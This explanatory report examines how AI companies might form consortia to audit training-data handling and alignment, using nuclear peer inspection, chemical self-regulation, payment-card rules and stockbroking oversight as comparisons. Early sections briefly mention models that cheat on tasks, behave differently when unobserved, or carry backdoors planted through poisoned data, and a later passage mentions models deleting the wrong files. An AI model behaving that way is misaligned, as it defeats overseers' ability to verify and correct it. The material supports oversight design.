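# Industry consortia for auditing AI data handling and alignment

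## What an industry audit consortium is and why AI companies might want one

An industry audit consortium is an organisation that competing companies set up and pay for to write common rules and have outsiders test whether each member follows them. Nuclear plant operators and payment-card networks have long had similar bodies. The companies that build the most capable AI models have no body that audits its members, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

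For AI, the rules would cover data handling and alignment. Data handling is what a company does with the text, images and conversations its models learn from. Alignment is, roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Outsiders have few ways to judge either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party scrutiny of AI companies, found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Since then, the six signatories of a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

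A *standard* is a written requirement for judging a company's conduct or product. A *protocol* is the ordered set of steps, records and tests a company uses to show it meets the standard. If a building code requires a door to resist fire for an hour, the code is the standard, and the furnace test with its temperature log is the protocol. An *external auditor* is a person or firm outside the company that examines the evidence and reports a conclusion others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures what a system or organisation is like.

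A *self-regulatory organisation* is an industry body that makes rules for its members and enforces them, sometimes with powers granted by law. A consortium that only publishes advice does not qualify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a planned AI body modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

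### How a model was made and what it does

Alignment is hard to audit because people often mean different things by the word. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out several definitions. Under one, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Under another, it is aligned when its observable behaviour matches what users or developers want. Neither definition covers what the system would do in a situation nobody has observed, which is where its aims matter most. A model could complete every ordinary task and still act differently when it had reason to think that nobody was checking.

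An auditor can test what a finished model does or check how the company made it. Testing the model reveals very little about how it was made, just as tasting an egg reveals very little about whether the hen went outdoors. To learn that, someone has to inspect the process. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, reviews methods that look for traces of particular data in a finished model, and concludes that they do not by themselves establish that the provider followed the declared process. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which presents a training run that outsiders can verify from start to finish, adds that even checks on the training process can fail if they are only probabilistic. A handful of data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and a spot check may well miss them.

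A company can follow its declared training process exactly and still produce a model that cheats on its tasks, because nobody can yet predict a model's behavior from its training process alone. An alignment audit therefore needs to examine both the training process and the finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access so that they can assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes".

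People sometimes use the phrase *process-alignment protocol* for the part of an audit that checks how a model was made, but it has no settled meaning. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) defines "process alignment" as a user's ability to control how an AI system produces its output, and gives the example of an image generator that lets people swap prompts partway through generating a picture. That meaning is unrelated to auditing. For audits, a workable definition is a protocol for showing that a developer trained, changed and released a model the way it says it did. Passing shows that the developer described this process truthfully, but the model may still be poorly aligned.

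### One promise, four stages

An AI company might promise users who opt out that it will not train on their conversations. Holding the company to this promise requires writing the rule, producing evidence, checking the evidence and acting on any failure.

Writing the rule is harder than it looks. Does the promise cover conversations from before the user opted out? Does it cover another model's summary of a conversation, or the thumbs-down the user left on a reply? Does "training" include training the filter that screens for abuse? If someone opts out in March, must the company retrain a model it finished in February? A usable draft might read: if an account's opt-out is in force on the day the company freezes a dataset, none of that account's conversations may enter the dataset, in original or paraphrased form, for any model. Some other drafts would be much easier to obey, which is one reason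 it matters who writes the rule.

Next, the company has to produce evidence. At a minimum it needs a dated log of opt-outs, a list of what went into each training run, and a way to match the two. It also has to give others reason to believe that it did not alter the list afterwards. Liu and Sharma (2026) offer a relevant method in *Training Witnesses*. The trainer records quick behavioural fingerprints of the model during training, and the verifier occasionally challenges the trainer to replay part of the run. The method allows exact queries about whether particular data, such as an opted-out user's, was in the run. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Leading commercial models are far larger, and the method has yet to be shown to work on them.

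The auditor's simplest check is to draw a random sample of opted-out conversations and search the training data for them. If a fraction *f* of those conversations leaked in and the auditor samples *n*, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a leak of 1% and a sample of 300, the chance is about 95%. With a leak of one in ten thousand, the same sample has a 3% chance, and the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations to get back to 95%. This assumes that the search can recognise a conversation after the company has cleaned and reformatted it, and that the company handed over the data it really used. The second assumption is more worrying, because even a perfect search of the wrong data would not show whether the real training data contained a leak. The auditor could also test the model by feeding it the opening of an opted-out conversation to see whether it supplies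 the rest. A match would be strong evidence of a breach, but the absence of one would mean little, because models do not repeat most of what they learn from.

Last, somebody has to act when the check turns up a breach. The company might have to delete the data, retrain the model, tell the affected users, pay a fine or leave the consortium.

The White House accord seems weak compared with this list. According to the timetable Stan reports, each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any standards to audit against, and those standards will be internal. The accord sets no deadline for completing the audits. Because the pledges are voluntary, acting on any failures is mostly left to the companies.

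### Why rivals might cooperate

AI companies might want to arrange audits jointly, rather than each hiring its own auditor, partly because customers cannot see inside any of these companies. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as adverse selection. A responsible developer pays for safety work while a less cautious one makes similar claims at lower cost, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the first one more. An audit to a private standard on private terms helps only a little, because buyers cannot compare it with another company's audit as they could under a common standard.

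A consortium also reduces the number of agreements that companies and evaluators have to negotiate. Six companies dealing separately with ten evaluators need sixty agreements, but only sixteen are needed if each party signs one with a central body. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for a body with both developers and outside evaluators as members, largely on the ground that too many parties had to coordinate one by one.

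Each AI company also has a stake in how its competitors behave, but no say in it without some joint arrangement. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 set back the whole nuclear industry, including operators who ran their plants well, and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal caused distrust that spread across companies and lasted for years. Brundage and colleagues cite both cases, and the lesson applies fairly well to AI. A user who learns that one chatbot company trained on private conversations will probably not check which of its rivals behaved better.

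The remaining reason is competitive. In this made-up example, companies A and B each decide whether to keep the opt-out promise strictly, which costs money and means giving up useful data, or to cut corners. The figures are profits in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the promise | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

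If B keeps the promise, A earns 6 by keeping it too and 8 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by keeping the promise and 3 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners either way, and B is in the same position, so both cut corners and earn 3 each instead of 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, identifies it by the ordering T > R > P > S. Here T is the 8 for cutting corners while the other company keeps the promise, R is the 6 when both keep it, P is the 3 when both cut corners, and S is the 1 for being the only one to keep it.

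Now let both companies join a consortium. Its auditor catches a corner-cutter half the time, the penalty is 6, and each member pays a fee of 1. Cutting corners carries an expected penalty of 3, and the table becomes:

| | B keeps the promise | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 4, B 0 | A −1, B −1 |

Keeping the promise is now the better choice whatever the rival does (5 against 4, or 0 against −1). In general, the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed both T − R and P − S, both 2 here. With a penalty of 6, the auditor must catch more than one breach in three. If it catches only one in five, the expected penalty drops to 1.2 and both companies go back to cutting corners. Each then ends up with 0.8, which is worse than the 3 they had with no audit, because they bear the cost of the audit as well as the expected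 penalty.

However, B can decline to join. If A joins alone and keeps its promise, A earns 0 and B earns 8, which is more than the 5 B would get as a member, so each company would like the other to go first. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only when everyone signs, because the companies then choose between 5 each and 3 each. Another is to reward membership. If governments, insurers or large customers moved 4 units of business from an unaudited company to an audited one, B would get only 4 by staying out if A joined, and each company would do better by joining whatever the other did. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to bring such rewards, and warn that patchy participation would put the responsible companies at a disadvantage.

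The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right game, though. Cobben and colleagues match it to races for capability, but they match the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other side cooperates too. Shared reputation makes the game more like a stag hunt. If fear of an industry-wide scandal cut the 8 in the first table to 5, A would do best to keep the promise unless its rival broke it. An auditor would then be useful mainly for reassurance, and a light penalty might be enough.

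The limited evidence on how people behave in such races comes from the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-player race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more but raised their own risk of a setback. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The participants were not running companies, and the findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered predictions had failed. Still, the results give some support to the idea that seeing a rival behave well matters, perhaps more than a harsher penalty does.

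Competition may also push companies toward better safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose the company with better safety practices and rivals then copy them. The evidence is Amodei's own experience of hiring at Anthropic, so it deserves somewhat less weight. If the effect is strong, companies need less policing than the tables suggest.

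### Why a company might still refuse

Secrecy is the obvious obstacle. To check the opt-out promise, an auditor must see what a company trained on, which the rivals who help fund the consortium would also like to know. Some details must also stay private for safety, since a full description of a model's safeguards helps people who want to break them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material, under strict terms, to financial auditors and to the security testers they pay to attack their systems. They concede that audits cost more when they provide more assurance. If the consortium charged every member the same fee, the smallest would find it hardest to afford.

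Joining a consortium carries two legal risks. Rivals who agree on common rules may violate antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. An audit that finds a breach also creates a written record, and a company's lawyers will consider who could seek it through a court.

Some companies may distrust the body, or the rivals who would run it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the planned body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Critics outside the industry worry about capture, where rules are bent to favour the companies they are meant to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Most governments would have trouble doing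 the whole job themselves, because they struggle to hire the experts and keep up with the technology. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour private auditors under public supervision. According to The Information, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government oversight.

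## Peer inspection in nuclear power and self-reporting in chemicals

American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each began regulating themselves after a disaster that made the public distrust the whole industry. The operators sent inspectors into one another's plants, while the manufacturers wrote codes of conduct and let each company assess itself. Nuclear plants became far more reliable over the next three decades. Chemical companies that adopted the codes cut pollution no faster than those that did not, and by some estimates more slowly.

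### Inside a nuclear plant evaluation

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to Three Mile Island. The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the shared risk that brought them together. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company with legal authority to run an American commercial reactor has belonged from the start. In 2007, dues from its 27 members covered most of its $81.6 million budget. The board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, so the companies INPO inspected also governed it.

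INPO evaluated each plant about every two years. Before each visit, a team of 15 to 20 people studied the plant's operating data. The team combined INPO staff with peers, who were reactor operators and specialists on loan from other utilities. A senior industry executive came along as an adviser. In 2006 members lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

At the plant, the team watched people work, covering operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection. It also watched operating crews handle emergencies in a simulator. The inspectors compared what they saw with written performance objectives, which INPO develops with the industry and which often go beyond what the law requires.

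The team then wrote a report on the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and INPO presented the results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. The chief executive also received a private rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 and sometimes heard impressions too subjective for the report. INPO defines a 5 as a level where "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". The utility replied in writing with the corrections it would make, and the next team checked whether it had made them.

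Other chief executives play a limited part in this. At their annual workshop in 1983, INPO gave them a set of indicators for each plant, including an overall assessment. The numerical rating grew out of that assessment, but INPO's board decided that the rating should be delivered privately, and members do not share the details of individual plants' results. Fellow executives matter more when a utility ignores its report. Under a procedure that INPO's board approved, INPO's chief executive first raises the matter with the utility's chief executive, then with the utility's board of directors, and can finally suspend the utility's membership.

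INPO had never suspended a utility by 2007, but the threat was serious because suspension would make insurance harder to get. The operators' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads the evaluation reports for anything that might affect whether it can insure a plant. INPO mentions only insurability, although people sometimes describe this as a link between ratings and premiums.

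The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up this system with its own inspections and the power to shut reactors down. INPO does not routinely send the NRC its reports on individual plants, though it encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a utility to report, INPO must make sure the NRC receives the report.

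The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026 with a section by INPO, shows that INPO still uses the two-yearly visits, the rating and the exit meeting. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants' data between visits, and it now sends small teams to strong plants and gives weak ones more attention. An AI consortium would probably need continuous monitoring even more, since a company might release several models between visits.

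### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of the system came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a history of the case for the company's board, and the company forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's top two executives. A year later it gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low", and followed up with a special letter because the company's managers had been so defensive at the exit meeting. The NRC raised similar concerns in June 1986. When INPO returned that October, it saw some improvement and improved the rating from 5 to 4.

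On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, had reported this after complaining to the company's managers without result. In later interviews, witnesses described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands in the control room, and at least one described a time when everybody there was asleep.

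INPO's inspectors had been right about the plant's management for more than two years, and they had criticised the supervision of its shift crews. But they had not discovered how bad things were, and they had raised the plant's rating five months before the shutdown. Scheduled visits are not very good at catching behaviour that people can stop for a week. The engineers were there on ordinary shifts, when the operators had less reason to change their behaviour.

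The shutdown did not persuade the company's leaders to change. Pate told a committee of the board in August 1987 that the company's basic approach was still the same. The next evaluation rated the plant 5 again, and at the exit meeting the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised. The company refused to let INPO see the evidence from its internal investigation until Pate insisted, and then let only one INPO manager read it, at headquarters. Pate then asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

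INPO could diagnose the problem and embarrass the people responsible, but unlike the regulator, it could not stop the reactors. *The Nation* (1987), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that in September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told the company's executives that the plant would not reopen soon, in what a spokesman called the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from Zech. Zech (1988) later wrote that the plant could not restart without substantial changes at all levels of the company.

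### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's record has improved greatly since 1979. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had each fallen by a factor of seven.

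It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper on the chemical industry, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this makes the effects of such programmes hard to identify. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and the operators were replacing old equipment and had a strong commercial reason to keep their reactors running. Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and the record is consistent with that, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate INPO's effect from those of these other factors.

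A later case suggests that the ratings missed important problems. In 2002 INPO circulated a report that attributed degradation of the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant to shortfalls in the plant's safety culture. INPO stated in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, the lowest rating, for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore cannot have had that rating in the years before the problem was found, even though it is meant for plants whose safety margin has shrunk.

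### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up these practices but did not specify the results they had to achieve. For instance, a company could satisfy one code's requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

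Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never did.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether this worked. American law requires larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave King and Lenox ten years of data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. They averaged these scores across each company's plants and compared how fast the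 companies improved.

Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began, and estimated that the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. Members had been dirtier than similar companies at the start, which fits the worry that some joined to hide a poor record behind the programme's reputation.

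The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. Few did, so the method might well miss a real effect in either direction. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that membership made pollution worse.

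A bigger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut were more likely to join, members would compare badly with non-members even if the programme was helping them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using the characteristics of a company's other plants, which can push the company to join without directly affecting the plant under study. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme even though nothing about that plant has changed. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

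Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset roughly four years of decline. The exact size is doubtful because in their working paper, which covered fewer plants, they mostly found no effect on pollution intensity and only sometimes an increase of 7–9%. They did not find in either version that the programme reduced pollution on average.

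The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010, so the benefit may have come mostly in the early years.

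The most likely reason the programme prevented accidents but not pollution is that accidents harm the company itself. An explosion destroys its equipment and injures its workers, whereas a steady leak mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may have used the safety advice because they wanted it, and ignored the advice on pollution. If so, AI companies might honestly report faults that annoy their customers, such as a model that deletes the wrong files. They would have less reason to look hard for conversations that ended up in the training data against users' wishes, because few of those users would find out.

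### What outside certification changed

The association tried to make the programme more credible in stages. In 1996 it introduced voluntary peer reviews within the industry, but these were not audits and did not look for regulatory breaches or measure emissions. In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group had tested members' openness by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About one plant in ten answered all nine. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, after the reviews had begun, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

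The association then made independent certification compulsory, as *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes. The association announced the change in 2002, launched it in 2005, and required every member to complete a first round of audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* still uses the line "Don't just take our word for it" to advertise these audits.

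Economists have not found that certification made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), a similar comparison of 1,136 plants, found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit. By 2002 the law already covered three-quarters of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so certification had less to add.

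What the auditors checked probably matters more. They certified that a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass even if its plant polluted heavily. An AI audit could go wrong in the same way if it confirmed that a company had a procedure for excluding opted-out conversations, a committee to oversee it and a form for recording exceptions, but never searched the training data for those conversations.

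Checking management systems can still help sometimes. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies, which found that plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than other plants did. But those plants had volunteered for certification, whereas members of Responsible Care had to accept it or leave the association, and some may have done the minimum.

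### Do the same conditions hold for AI companies?

The nuclear and chemical programmes differed in several ways at once, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered most.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | INPO staff and peers from other utilities | Each company assessed itself | Auditors that each company hires under the White House accord |
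| **Sanctions** | Pressure on the board, then suspension and trouble getting insurance | Expulsion, which the association never used | Mostly up to the companies |
| **Members** | Every operator (27 members in 2007) | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Six signatories |
| **Regulator** | Inspects plants and can close them | Enforces the law separately from the programme | No standing US agency licenses models and inspects training |

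The nearest thing to an experiment came in 2005, when the chemical industry introduced outside inspectors but sanctions stayed weak. The disappointing results suggest that inspection achieves little when companies face few consequences for doing badly. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute INPO's success partly to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King made a similar point in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of programmes that work.

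Peer inspection would be difficult to copy in AI. The outsiders who best understand a frontier company's training methods work for its competitors, and they would learn a great deal from a two-week inspection. Nuclear operators had less to fear, since government regulation limited competition between them. They have kept INPO going even though some utilities now compete, partly by agreeing not to share information about costs and power sales. AI companies would struggle to keep commercially sensitive information out of inspections, because an inspector would need to know how a company filters its data and what it rewards a model for. A consortium could employ permanent inspectors and bar them from joining a competitor for some years after they leave. That would protect secrets better, but the inspectors' knowledge would go out of date quickly.

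The inspectors would also have less to measure. A nuclear team can look at radiation doses and emergency shutdowns, which mean roughly the same thing at every plant. AI companies have no agreed way to count alignment failures, and a company that looks harder for them will find more. A rating from 1 to 5 would therefore depend heavily on the inspectors' judgement, at least at first.

AI companies are closer to the chemical industry on sanctions. Losing a place in the White House accord would not stop a company from releasing a model. INPO had an advantage because its members needed insurance and the insurer wanted to see INPO's reports. An AI consortium would have to control something its members could not easily do without, or persuade whoever does to require membership. Otherwise, as the payoffs in the earlier example suggest, cutting corners will remain attractive.

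The small number of companies is the most encouraging similarity with nuclear power. Six companies can watch each other more easily than 160 can. But every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, while many AI developers, including the Chinese companies behind the strongest open-weight models, have not signed the accord. Small numbers also make expulsion harder. If six members share the costs equally, expelling one cuts the consortium's income by a sixth, and the others may prefer to forgive it.

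The lack of a regulator like the NRC is probably the most serious gap. A government may have other ways to block a dangerous model, but without its own inspectors it would depend on what the company or the auditor chose to tell it. At Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric received accurate private warnings for more than two years from people its executives had reason to respect, and it still took an order from the NRC to shut the plant. Without government oversight, a member of the planned AI standards body that behaved as Philadelphia Electric did could carry on.

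### Should ratings be confidential?

INPO and its members keep evaluation reports confidential and try to keep them out of lawsuits. The main argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. Staff are more likely to show an inspector a problem if it will not appear in the newspapers, and an inspector can pass on a suspicion that would be unfair to publish. Peers may also be more willing to give a bad rating in private. An engineer from one AI company might hesitate to give a rival a 5 if the news would drive away the rival's customers, or might be too eager to give it for the same reason.

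Secrecy helped Pate write bluntly to Philadelphia Electric, but the company still withheld its internal investigation from INPO, even though INPO had promised confidentiality. Nobody seems to have measured how much public ratings would reduce candour, so it is hard to know how much weight the argument for secrecy deserves.

The objection is that the public cannot check the ratings or act on them. People living near Peach Bottom in January 1986 had a strong interest in knowing that it had just received INPO's lowest rating. INPO told the chief executive instead, and he did not fix the plant. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the inspectors are going easy on their own industry. INPO reports that the number of plants in its lower categories has fallen substantially, but that could mean either that the plants have improved or that the inspectors have become more lenient.

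Confidential ratings are easier to defend in nuclear power because they are not the only check. The NRC also inspects plants itself, and its commissioners questioned Philadelphia Electric's managers in a public meeting. In chemicals, the law made every large plant report its emissions, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care was failing. They note that their study would have been almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, since there is no comparable public record of what companies train on or how often their models misbehave.

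An AI consortium could publish some of its results without losing all candour. It could keep interview notes and technical details private but release each member's rating after a delay of, say, six months, which would give the company time to fix any problems. If members would not accept that, the consortium could publish how many of them received each rating and give the full reports to a government body. With only six members, though, people would still try to guess which company had received a 5.

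## Rules backed by exclusion in payment cards, stockbroking and web security

A shop that cannot take cards, a stockbroker without a licence or a certificate issuer that browsers reject would lose most of its business, whereas a chemical company that left Responsible Care could carry on selling chemicals. In payments, the card brands and the banks that work with them can shut a company out. American stockbrokers answer to a self-regulatory organisation overseen by a federal agency, and certificate issuers depend on browser makers to accept them.

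### Payment cards

Any organisation that handles payment-card data is supposed to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers matters such as encryption, passwords and network monitoring. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up the PCI Security Standards Council to manage the standard in September 2006, as the council announced in *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). The founders share ownership and governance equally, according to the council's *About Us*. The card brands mostly write rules for other companies, such as shops and payment processors, so they have less reason to be lenient than the companies at INPO, which ran the inspectorate that inspected them. But the brands may be more tempted to make shops bear the cost of fraud.

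The council also approves the assessors. Each year, a large shop hires one to test its systems against the standard and gives the report to the bank that handles its card payments. Most small shops instead fill in a yearly questionnaire about themselves.

The PCI Security Standards Council leaves enforcement to the card brands and the banks, which act through their contracts. Its chief technology officer said in the council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that it "is not involved with the enforcement of compliance". A shop has a contract with its bank, and the bank's own contract with Visa makes it responsible for the shops it serves. If a shop breaks the rules, Visa charges the bank, which recovers the money from the shop. For example, after hackers stole card data from the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa took about $13 million from Genesco's two banks. The banks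 recovered the money from Genesco, which sued Visa to get it back.

The brands can also cut a company off completely. In 2005 hackers broke into CardSystems Solutions, which processed card payments for shops, and exposed about 40 million accounts. An auditor had certified its security the year before under an earlier Visa scheme. Visa and American Express announced they would stop letting CardSystems handle their cards. Its chief executive complained to Congress that coming forward about the breach was putting the company out of business, and its owners sold it within months.

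Even with these penalties, many companies do not keep to the standard. Verizon, a telecoms company that also carries out PCI assessments, tracks the share of organisations that meet every requirement at an interim check during the yearly cycle. The share was only 11.1% in 2012 but had climbed to a peak of 55.4% by 2016, according to Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights*. It then fell to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. In 2020 it rose to 43.3%, or 75 of the 173 organisations counted in Verizon's *Methodology*. The sample changed from year to year, and organisations from the Asia-Pacific region made up a much larger share of it in 2020, so some of these changes may reflect the sample rather than compliance.

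These rates sound worse than they are, because an organisation fails if it lapses on any one of the 448 controls in the 2020 data. If every control had a 99.8% chance of being in place, independently of the others, only about 41% of organisations would pass. The pass rate for such a long checklist is a poor measure of how serious the failures are. An AI consortium would do better to publish which requirements a company failed and for how long.

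The speed of the lapses is more worrying. Verizon estimated in 2019 that fewer than half of organisations have programmes that stop controls from slipping within a few months of validation. In an earlier report quoted by Digital Transactions, Verizon warned that a pass proves only that a company "was able to demonstrate compliance at that moment" for the sample the assessor checked.

Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, hackers who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login copied about 40 million card numbers from its tills. The breach cost Target $292 million before insurance, but the card brands never stopped it from taking cards. The brands would have lost a great deal of business by cutting off a chain with nearly 1,800 American stores, whereas shops that used CardSystems could switch to another processor.

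Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it looks, because about half of the organisations Verizon assessed were not fully compliant either. Investigators who know that a breach happened and have hundreds of controls to check will also nearly always find one that had lapsed. Verizon also found that the breached organisations did worse on ten of the standard's 12 main requirements. That is better evidence that the controls help, but it does not show that certification keeps them in place.

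### Stockbroking

A firm that wants to do securities business with the American public must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation. Brokers set up its main predecessor in 1939. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a critic of FINRA's powers, recounts that Congress required nearly all brokers to join such an organisation in 1983 and that a merger created FINRA in 2007.

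FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Representatives of the firms sit on FINRA's board alongside members of the public, and the firms' fees provide most of its funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file proposed rules and fee changes with the SEC, which can also amend or delete any FINRA rule.

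FINRA chooses which firms to examine partly by how much risk they pose. It carried out 970 of these examinations in 2025, along with more than 6,500 examinations and investigations into specific concerns. It also searches an average of 885 billion market events a day for signs of manipulation. Unlike an AI developer's training runs, a broker's trades leave a record outside the firm, so FINRA does not have to rely on what the firm chooses to show it.

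If a firm disputes a charge, a FINRA hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The figures below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and, for 2025, from the annual report.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms expelled** | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Firms suspended** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
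| **People barred** | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
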